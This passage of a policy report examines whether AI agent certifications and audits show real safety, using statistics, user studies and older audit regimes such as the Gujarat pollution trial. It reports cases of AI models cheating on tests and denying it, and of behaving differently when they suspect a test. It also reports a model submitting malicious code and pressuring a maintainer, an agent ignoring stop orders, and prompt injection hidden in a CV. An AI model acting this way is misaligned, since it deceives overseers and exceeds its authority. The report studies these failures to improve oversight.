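Regulators can also disagree about which agents are dangerous. Singapore's proposed guidelines give more weight to complexity than the OCC does, so a simple program that pays invoices automatically might fall in a high risk tier in New York and a lower one in Singapore.

### State laws, federal orders and the industry accord

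Premise 2 could still fail if a general law set the technical details for agents. The main American candidates mostly cover frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and their developers.

| Source | Whom it covers | What it does | Technical requirements for agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Requires a published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers | No; each developer writes its own framework |
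| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Requires a published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No; again left to developers |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Has similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No, though the auditors will need something to audit against |
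| Federal order of December 2025 | Federal agencies | Directs them to challenge and discourage state AI laws | No; left to Congress |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Federal agencies, and developers that volunteer | Sets up government access to frontier models before their wider release | No; its benchmarks concern models' hacking abilities |
| Industry accord of 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight | No; left to later meetings between the companies |

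The details of the New York and Illinois laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The state laws cover some of what sector regimes miss. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to address the risks of using their own models internally. But it focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An invoice agent that sends $2 million to a fraudster falls far below that threshold. SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A NIST text on agents could therefore influence developers through a general statute, without the involvement of any sector authority.

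The December 2025 order could weaken the state laws without replacing them. According to the Federal Register (2025), it requires the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and states with "onerous" laws can lose some broadband funding. It also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. A president can't repeal a state statute, so the laws stand until a court or Congress overrides them. The order also calls for a proposed federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, but the proposal must leave in place lawful state rules on the state's own procurement and use of AI. Even if Congress adopted it, California could still refuse to buy an agent that can release payments. Such purchasing conditions would become relatively more important if the general laws were overridden.

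Executive Order 14409 offers the federal government early access to some AI models, but it does not extend to the furniture maker's agent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies will use a classified process to identify the models it covers, based on their cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Service warns of gaps if major developers decline or the reviews are too short. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, but advises developers to watch for standards from such voluntary schemes appearing later in regulation or government purchasing. That would be another example of premises 4 and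 5. Standards can't easily spread this way while the framework's text is secret, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging the White House to publish it.

The accord comes closest to a rule on how agents behave. Its signatories, who lead Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, agreed to work to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That wording describes the recent incidents well, but the accord has no test for such behaviour. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. Deutscher notes that the companies already had several of the practices in place, which didn't prevent the breach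 at Hugging Face.

The accord and the Illinois law may still create demand for technical standards, because outside auditors need criteria. Deutscher mentions AIUC's framework, AIUC-1, as work the industry has already started. It isn't an obvious fit, since it assesses particular agents that companies deploy, while the accord is about how developers train and control their models.

Congress may still act. In June, two House members released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. According to EY (2026), the draft is more than 250 pages long and includes mandatory third-party audits, transparency reports and incident reporting for frontier developers. Those duties closely resemble the ones in state laws, so even if the bill passed, someone else would probably have to decide what an invoice agent may do.

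### How far "de facto rulebook" is accurate

Premise 2 holds in the United States for now, and the EU's AI Act remains a partial exception. Premise 6 holds for some requirements and some customers. For agents that vendors sell to businesses, a common set of rules on separate accounts, least privilege, logging and supplier checks seems to be forming, because bank examiners, federal assessors and SOC 2 accountants all ask about roughly the same things. "De facto rulebook" fairly describes these rules, even for a furniture maker.

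Sector rules are not much of a rulebook for the rest of agent safety. Each vendor and customer still mostly decides how often an agent may make mistakes or exceed its instructions, and the main constraints on the agents that AI companies run internally are their developers' own policies and a few state laws. The word "sectoral" may also prove misleading. If buyers adopt the combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 review, the most detailed rules for ordinary business agents will come from an accountants' association and an insurance start-up, and only part of the demand for them will have come from regulated firms.

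## What conformity shows about an agent's safety

A vendor can get an invoice agent certified with good paperwork and sensible account settings, without anyone measuring how often the agent goes wrong. A furniture maker that buys the agent might assume that it rarely pays the wrong people, but the certificate may not support this.

### Three meanings of a certificate

A certificate can attest that a process exists, that a control is in place, or that harm is rare.

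| What it attests | What the assessor looks at | Example for the invoice agent | How harm could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A process exists | Policies, risk assessments, minutes | The company reviews the agent's risks every year | The company reviews a serious risk and accepts it |
| A control is in place | Settings, account lists, logs | The agent's login can't release payments | The agent prepares a wrong payment and a clerk releases it |
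| Harm is rare | Results from many payments or realistic tests | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 payments is wrong | The one wrong payment is for $2 million |

ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about processes. Least privilege is a control, and a SOC 2 Type II report adds evidence that such controls worked over several months. Almost no certificates show that an agent rarely causes harm. AIUC-1 provides some evidence of this, because AIUC also tests how the agent responds to attacks.

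For ordinary software, good processes and controls are fairly good evidence about outcomes. A payroll program that calculates an employee's tax correctly today will normally do so tomorrow if the figures and the program stay the same. It may still have bugs, but a tester who finds one can usually reproduce it, fix it and confirm the fix.

An agent is less predictable because it can take different actions on the same invoice in different runs. This variation may also be greatest in the cases that matter most. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a language model sorted software tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting files. It gave ten clear tools the same labels in all ten runs, but its action labels for five of ten difficult tools changed between runs. An assessor who tests the invoice agent only on tidy invoices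 could therefore overestimate its consistency.

Agents also change after the assessment, when the developer updates the model or the vendor adds a tool. If one hidden instruction fails, a fraudster can reword it and try again the next day. A model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently, which a payroll program normally can't do.

### What 60 correct payments show

Suppose an assessor picks 60 of the invoice agent's payments at random and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If the agent's failure rate is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the sample, but any lower one remains plausible. If the agent makes 2,000 payments a day, the clean sample is compatible with about 97 failures a day.

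The agent may be much better than that. But an agent that got 1% of its payments wrong, or 20 a day, would still produce a clean sample 55% of the time.

More trials bring the bound down, roughly to three divided by the number of trials:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows at 2,000 payments a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 97 a day |
| 900 | 0.33% | 7 a day |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 1 a day |
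| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days |

An assessor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If a clerk takes three minutes to check each payment, checking them all takes 1,500 hours. If one payment is wrong, the assessor needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to reach the same conclusion.

The test counts in the middle rows are close to those KPMG and ElevenLabs reported for their AIUC-1 certificates. But the bound applies only to a random sample of ordinary work. Testers who simulate attacks choose their cases, so their results don't give a failure rate for everyday invoices.

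Even 30,000 clean trials are weak evidence that an agent can withstand a fraudster, because a fraudster doesn't pick invoices at random. Suppose 1 in 50,000 possible invoice layouts fools the agent into changing a supplier's bank details. A random test of 30,000 layouts would miss the problem 55% of the time, but a fraudster who finds a layout that works can send it every day.

An update raises a different problem, because the trials tested the old model. The vendor can run the new one on stored invoices, much as the warfarin company would test each new model on 2,000 past cases. This takes little work if the correct answers are already on file. But stored invoices won't show how the agent uses a tool it gained after they arrived.

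### Rules in the agent's instructions

Companies often try to control an agent by writing a rule into its instructions. An assessor can easily confirm that the rule is there, but the agent may not follow it.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested this with twelve language models in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*. Each model played an office assistant that recommended suppliers over Slack and was told to get good value. An employee asked it to choose one of five toner cartridge suppliers. Three charged around $3,000 and delivered within three days. The other two charged more than $5,000 and took at least a week, but were certified to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management.

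The instructions also mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. In some runs they required certified suppliers, while in others they only mentioned the regulation or expressly allowed the agent to use any supplier. The researchers also varied the size and likelihood of the fine, added pressures such as a deadline, and ran each combination 25 times.

| Condition | How often the models chose a certified supplier |
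|---|---|
| Direct command, no fine mentioned | 100% for ten models; 96% and 83% for the others |
| Direct command, small and unlikely fine | 34% to 100% |
| Neutral wording, no fine mentioned | 19% to 100% |
| Neutral wording, small and unlikely fine, urgent deadline | 0% to 9% |
| The same, plus an order to obey all laws whatever the user asks | 100% for one model; 0% to 45% for the others |

An assessor who tried only the direct command would have found nothing wrong with ten of the twelve models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was one of the ten, but its compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely. The model seems to have treated the small fine as a price worth paying. A manager's blanket permission reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and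 fine level.

Some of these results are less alarming than they look. Across all wordings and fines, the models' average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, but that includes runs in which the agent had permission to use any supplier. Under the deadline, the certified suppliers were too slow, and a human buyer might have made the same choice. The agents only recommended a supplier and didn't place the order. Most of the models were ones that companies can download and run themselves, and the set did not include the strongest models of late 2026. With 25 runs per model and condition, each result could be off by about ten percentage points either way.

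Still, the instruction to obey all laws is the kind of control a company might show an assessor. Under deadline pressure, which a payment agent will often face from urgent invoices, it fully worked for only one model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) compared compliance scores directly with behaviour in twelve agents for health care and finance. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent, which makes the software used in the study, so the results need some caution. The agents used three models of different strength, each with either a sparse or a thorough set-up. The software scored every agent from 0 to 100 on behaviour, context (its instructions, tools and safeguards), compliance and governance. Each agent then faced ten new traps.

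A health care agent with a weak model scored 92 for compliance and 93 for governance but failed the new test. A finance agent passed with scores of 75 and 79. Both had a combined score of 80. The difference was in behaviour, where the health care agent scored 52 and the finance agent scored 96.

The results listed in Bousetouane's paper don't support its claim that the combined score predicted failures better than the behaviour score alone. Every agent that passed had scored at least 96 on behaviour, and none that failed had scored much above 52, so the behaviour score alone would have sorted all twelve correctly.

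The set-up still made a large difference. In 10,000 adversarial exchanges, agents with the sparse set-up failed 65.74% of the time and those with the thorough one 17.84%. For the mid-strength model, failures fell from about 50% to 0.5%. The thorough set-up combined better instructions, clearer tools, safeguards and governance records, so the study can't show how much each helped. The records presumably helped least, since a record of who approved an agent doesn't change what the agent reads or does.

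### Do human approvers catch errors?

Human approval is one of the most common safeguards for agents. An assessor can check that an invoice agent's payments wait for a clerk's approval and can find the clerk's name in the log, but these checks don't show whether the clerk would stop a bad payment.

In the main part of Yan's study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these oversteps (96 of 238).

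Neither alternative did better. For one group, an AI reviewer approved routine actions and passed the rest to the participants. It flagged all seven excessive actions, but the participants approved 46.1% of them. Participants in another group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money. They mostly chose "ask me", and about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. All three groups felt similarly in control.

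The simulation may make people look more careless than they are, because no real money or messages were at stake. Some of the extra actions were also fairly helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. But even excluding that call, participants who had to approve each action let through 32% of the excessive ones.

People do much worse when an attacker has taken over the agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents in nine scenarios. In one, a hidden note in a CV biased an agent helping to choose a job candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it. Technical experts were more vulnerable in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. A clerk could make the same mistake with an agent that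 matches every invoice to a purchase order but has picked up a fraudster's bank details.

Part of the problem is that approvers may lack the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't make the consequences clear, for example because a routine-looking command ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see. The study covered only reports of trouble, so it doesn't show how often approval works. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information an approver needs may not be in the action itself. A $9,000 payment looks normal to a clerk who doesn't know that the agent has already paid the same supplier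 four times that day.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make oversight worse, because of the approval fatigue that NIST warns about. Suppose one of the day's 500 payments is fraudulent. A filter that sends the clerk only five payments might have a 70% chance of including the fraudulent one. If the clerk reads those five carefully and stops 90% of bad payments, the company has a 63% chance of stopping the fraud. If the company sends all 500, the clerk will see the fraudulent one but, after hours of clicking, might stop it only 30% of the time. An assessor who just counts approvals would prefer the second system, even though it is less likely to stop the fraud.

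A better check would be to place fake bad payments in the approval queue and count how many the clerk stops. The count would be evidence of whether the control works, and getting it would take far less effort than running 30,000 trials.

### Models that suspect a test

Frontier models now often consider whether they are being tested. In one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model did so in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

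A model's awareness of a test is harmless if the model behaves as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates this awareness from its effect on behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behavioural audits and, in 43% of the transcripts, found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, an assessor can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

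A batch of invoices from "Test Supplier Ltd" would be an obvious sign to the invoice agent that it is being tested. Okamoto and colleagues set their experiment in an ordinary office chat to make it look less like a test. An assessor can also check for everyday mistakes by sampling real payments from the logs, which largely avoids the problem. Sampling is less useful for attacks, because the sample may not contain any.

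An assessor can't rely on asking the agent what it did. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated; most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI treats the number of attempts it detected as a minimum, since its monitor may have missed some. Hacking tasks are very different from paying invoices, so the rates don't apply there, but an assessor should still prefer logs that the agent can't edit to the agent's own account.

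### Limits that work whatever the agent intends

Auditors can answer much of this well by pointing to the limits outside the model that Nannini and colleagues recommend. If the bank's payment interface rejects every release from the agent's login, the limit holds whatever the agent tries to do, even after a model update or when the agent has recognised a test. The interface is ordinary software, so auditors can get good evidence that it works by attempting a few payments and checking the settings.

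AISI relied on similar reasoning after a serious incident in its own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Nobody had authorised either action. AISI (2026) has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring because it holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

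*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes several ways to build such limits in regulated settings. A company can give an agent read-only access, or let it write drafts that someone else must finalise. It can also add a checkpoint, which always stops the work at a fixed step, unlike escalation, where the agent decides when to ask for help. An auditor can confirm a checkpoint by looking at the workflow, but how well escalation works depends on the agent's judgement.

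A limit can also make the unknown failure rate less important. Suppose the invoice agent may release up to $20,000 in payments a day, and an employee reconciles them every evening. Even if every payment is wrong, the company can lose at most $20,000 before the evening check. The assessor can confirm this without knowing whether the agent fails 0.01% or 5% of the time.

Logs help the company trace a wrong payment and fix the cause, though they don't stop the payment. They also gradually supply the missing evidence on outcomes, because an agent that makes 2,000 payments a day reaches 30,000 in 15 days. The company still has to find the errors, for instance through duplicate checks and suppliers' complaints. Logs can also help reviewers find broken rules. In the purchasing experiment, 96% of the replies that chose an uncertified supplier mentioned the regulation, so a reviewer searching for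 it would have found most of them. Mistral Small had the highest share of such replies that didn't mention the regulation, at 7.4%, although it was among the most compliant models.

Stop mechanisms limit how long a failure lasts, but only if they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and carried on when told to stop. An assessor should therefore check that a stop button cuts off the agent's access rather than just sending it a message.

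Even process certificates have some value as evidence of an agent's safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, risk can depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model.

The reply is more convincing about the size of losses than about their number. An agent needs some access to be useful, and it can do harm with whatever access it has. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) makes the related point that potential harm grows with the agent's access and the stakes of its task, and the OCC's risk tiers rest on a similar assumption. Limits also cost money. If the $20,000 cap keeps holding up legitimate payments, the company will be tempted to raise it, and the agent's record of correct payments will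 seem to justify the increase even if nobody has tested the agent against fraud.

### Which harms remain

Standard controls cover some of the invoice agent's possible failures much better than others:

| Harm | What standard controls do | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | Caps limit the loss, and duplicate checks catch some errors | Plausible errors below the cap, such as paying the wrong one of two similar suppliers |
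| Prompt injection | Narrow access limits what a fraudster can make the agent do | Misuse of the access that the agent needs for its job |
| Excessive access | Least privilege removes unnecessary permissions, and auditors can check this well | Permissions that the company grants because the agent might need them one day |
| Uninstructed actions | Blocked permissions stop forbidden steps, and logs can reveal attempts | Unwanted actions that no setting blocks, and how often the agent tries them |
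| A series of acceptable actions with a bad result | Daily totals catch some patterns | Combinations that nobody thought to limit |

The gaps in the last two rows can occur together. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an unexpected action in pursuit of an assigned goal can be hard to spot in real time, and the problems can compound as the agent keeps working. For example, the invoice agent might mark a supplier as "pre-approved" to get one late invoice paid. Every later invoice from that supplier would then skip the approval step. Each payment would look normal in the log, and the agent's account would have exactly the permissions the assessor had approved.

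## Whether compliance regimes have improved outcomes

A compliance regime can make agents safer overall even if its certificates are weak evidence about any one agent. If 500 companies have to review their agents' permissions every year, some will probably find and remove a dangerous permission. No compliance regime for agents has existed long enough for anyone to measure such effects, so the evidence has to come from older regimes in factories, hospitals and office networks.

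### Two accounts of what compliance does

Some sociologists think that organisations comply largely for show. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt the policies, plans and departments that outsiders expect because doing so makes them look legitimate. If these formal structures get in the way of daily work, organisations keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. For example, a company's AI committee might approve a risk register every quarter while the accounts department gives the invoice agent whatever access makes it fastest.

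*Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (Edelman, 1992) describes how employers responded to US civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what they had to do. They set up equal opportunity offices and written procedures to show that they were complying. Edelman and colleagues later studied about 1,000 federal court opinions and found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. A law that requires "appropriate" oversight of AI agents could similarly lead companies to set up offices and procedures that courts accept without asking whether they make the agents safer.

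*The Audit Society* (Power, 1997) added that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, because the systems leave documents behind. Organisations then arrange themselves to be easy to audit. If these three accounts are right, the usual result is checkbox conformity, where organisations meet the assessable wording of a requirement without reducing the risk it was written for.

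The rival account is that required routines gradually change what people do, even if the organisation adopted them for show. The person who carries out the yearly review of permissions, for example, learns what the agents can do and starts to notice problems. Hallett (2010), in *The Myth Incarnate*, described a US elementary school where accountability rules had meant little in practice until a new principal enforced them, causing considerable turmoil among the teachers. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* (2017) argues that voluntary programmes focused on a firm's internal practices can have significant effects beyond their official purpose. A quality standard might therefore also prevent injuries.

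The two accounts make different predictions:

| Question | If firms comply for show | If routines change practice |
|---|---|---|
| Do outcomes improve? | Only at firms that wanted to improve anyway | At reluctant firms too |
| When? | Mostly around the time of the audit | Gradually, as staff learn |
| Do assessors' findings match independent measurements? | No, the findings look better | Yes, roughly |

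### Certified and uncertified organisations

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster. Adopters' injury rates also fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not, possibly because better routines prevented minor accidents but not the few expensive ones.

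These results give some support to the routine account, but the effect on injuries was small. The comparison may also be skewed, because researchers can match companies on observable traits such as size and industry, but not easily on how good the managers are. Well-run companies may be more likely both to adopt ISO 9001 and to survive.

Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Facilities that implemented the standard well had better environmental results, but those that put little time or money into maintaining their systems did not differ significantly from facilities without the standard, as Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports. Certification therefore seems to be associated with better results at only some firms, and a customer can't tell which kind it is dealing with because both hold the same certificate.

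Hospitals provide a much larger sample. A US hospital can qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, either through a private accreditor, which it pays, or through an inspection by a state agency. Lam and colleagues (2018), in a BMJ study of more than four million Medicare patients at 4,400 hospitals, compared the two groups:

| Outcome | Privately accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
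|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' average rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Private accreditation was associated with slightly fewer readmissions for medical conditions than state inspection, but patients were a little happier at the state-inspected hospitals. The difference in deaths did not meet the preset threshold for statistical significance. These results are disappointing for private accreditors, but they don't show that inspection is useless, because every hospital in the study had to pass either a private or a state inspection.

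In *Proactive versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Kwon and Johnson found that health care organisations that invested in security before a data breach had fewer failures than those that invested only after one. The benefit was smaller when an outside requirement had prompted the investment, as the decoupling account predicts.

Their later study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), examined a federal programme that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records if they attested to meeting certain standards, including some on security. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, and compared how their breaches changed. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not improve further the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and later fell. Routines plausibly reduce accidents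 over time as staff get used to new systems, but attackers also adapt, so a one-off improvement may not last. An invoice agent faces both accidents and attacks, and regular reviews may be better at preventing its duplicate payments than at stopping fraudsters who change their methods.

### The claims figure for Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British certification scheme for basic computer security. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and security updates. An organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews the answers. At the "Plus" level, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. The government requires the certificate for some of its contracts.

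On the tenth anniversary of Cyber Essentials in 2024, the UK's cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, announced that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. According to the government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, ministers had always believed in the scheme and could "now prove" that it works. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the 92% figure to the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. The government published an independent evaluation on the same day as the announcement. That evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), cites a figure of 80%, based on claims in 2022. The 80% figure compares certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate.

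Neither figure proves that certification prevents attacks, because careful organisations may be more likely to get certified. Suppose certification has no effect, and careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim each year while careless ones have a 10% chance. If all certified organisations are careful but only a fifth of uncertified ones are, 1% of certified organisations will claim each year, compared with 8.2% of uncertified ones (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10%). Certified organisations would then be 88% less likely to claim.

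That example assumes that certification separates careful organisations from the rest almost perfectly. Suppose instead that 80% of certified organisations are careful, compared with 20% of the others. If careful organisations have a 2% chance of a claim and the rest have a 6% chance, the claim rates are 2.8% for certified organisations and 5.2% for the others, which is only 46% lower for the certified group. So selection could explain much of the reported figure, but it would have to be extreme to explain all of it. Selection is certainly possible, since fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held the certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

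The evaluation's surveys can't establish whether the scheme improved outcomes. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former users and 516 organisations that had never held the certificate, but could not match the two groups in detail. Of the users, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But users also thought they would largely have adopted the controls anyway, with average ratings between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10 for the five control areas. Among those who used the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not and 57% couldn't tell.

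Some of the interviews are better evidence for the routine account. One large business realised through Cyber Essentials that it had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. The controls also seem effective once they are in place. Pye Tait Consulting cite a 2015 analysis in which the controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. A later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms found 137 vulnerabilities, of which the controls fully mitigated 69% and partly mitigated 29%. Neither study shows how often a certificate leads an organisation to put the controls in place.

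### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, because it assigned firms to the new regime at random rather than according to their motivation. In 1996 Gujarat's High Court had ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom each plant chose and paid. The scheme had safeguards on paper: auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

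Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

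The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a trial at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system, and the others got a new one with four changes:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, averaging 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
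3. **Rechecks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a few weeks.
4. **Rewards for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To compare the two groups, the researchers also had the colleges recheck some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

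| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of particulates (soot and dust) just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the particulate limit, while the rechecks found that 59% were. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would not attract the regulator's attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

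Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more violations at the plants in the new system. The change therefore wasn't due to better auditors, since how honestly a firm reported depended on who paid it and whether anyone might check its work.

The plants' response was weaker. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

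Pollution could fall without many more plants obeying the law because the worst plants were so far over the limits. For one common measure of water pollution, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre, while the average reading at plants whose waste received no later treatment was 191. A plant that cut its reading from 600 to 300 would pollute much less but still be at ten times the limit.

The dirtiest plants also risked the harshest penalties. When the regulator acted on readings above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings less than 50% over the limit. Accurate reports therefore mattered most to the plants with the highest readings, which were the ones that reduced their pollution.

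The result for reports is much more certain than the result for pollution. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in pollution runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The researchers have good reasons not to cap them, since those plants had long records of violations, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

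The trial also can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. Duflo and colleagues think higher fees alone would have done little, because auditors could have kept the money and changed nothing. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures tentative. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the recheckers might begin to collude with the auditors.

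A parallel experiment in Gujarat shows that more checking alone is not enough. The same four researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants, choosing the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that compliance increased only slightly. The extra inspections rarely led to a serious penalty because they found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself.

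Evidence from other countries supports the finding that audit results depend on who pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. The study was not an experiment, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways.

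Gujarat eventually adopted the reform. Its revised audit scheme of January 2015 includes random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial. The national rules that India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August also call for random assignment but leave the fees to later guidelines. They also let auditors take on work "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under audit. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that experts think the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence.

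### PIP and Delve

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women and filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit, so the staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. The inspectors never tested an implant or examined the purchase records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

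A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison in 2013. TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too, and the courts found its responsibility harder to determine. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU law now requires certifiers of such devices to make at least one unannounced visit every five years and to test samples. A vendor of AI agents could cheat on an announced test even more easily, by running a more careful model that day.

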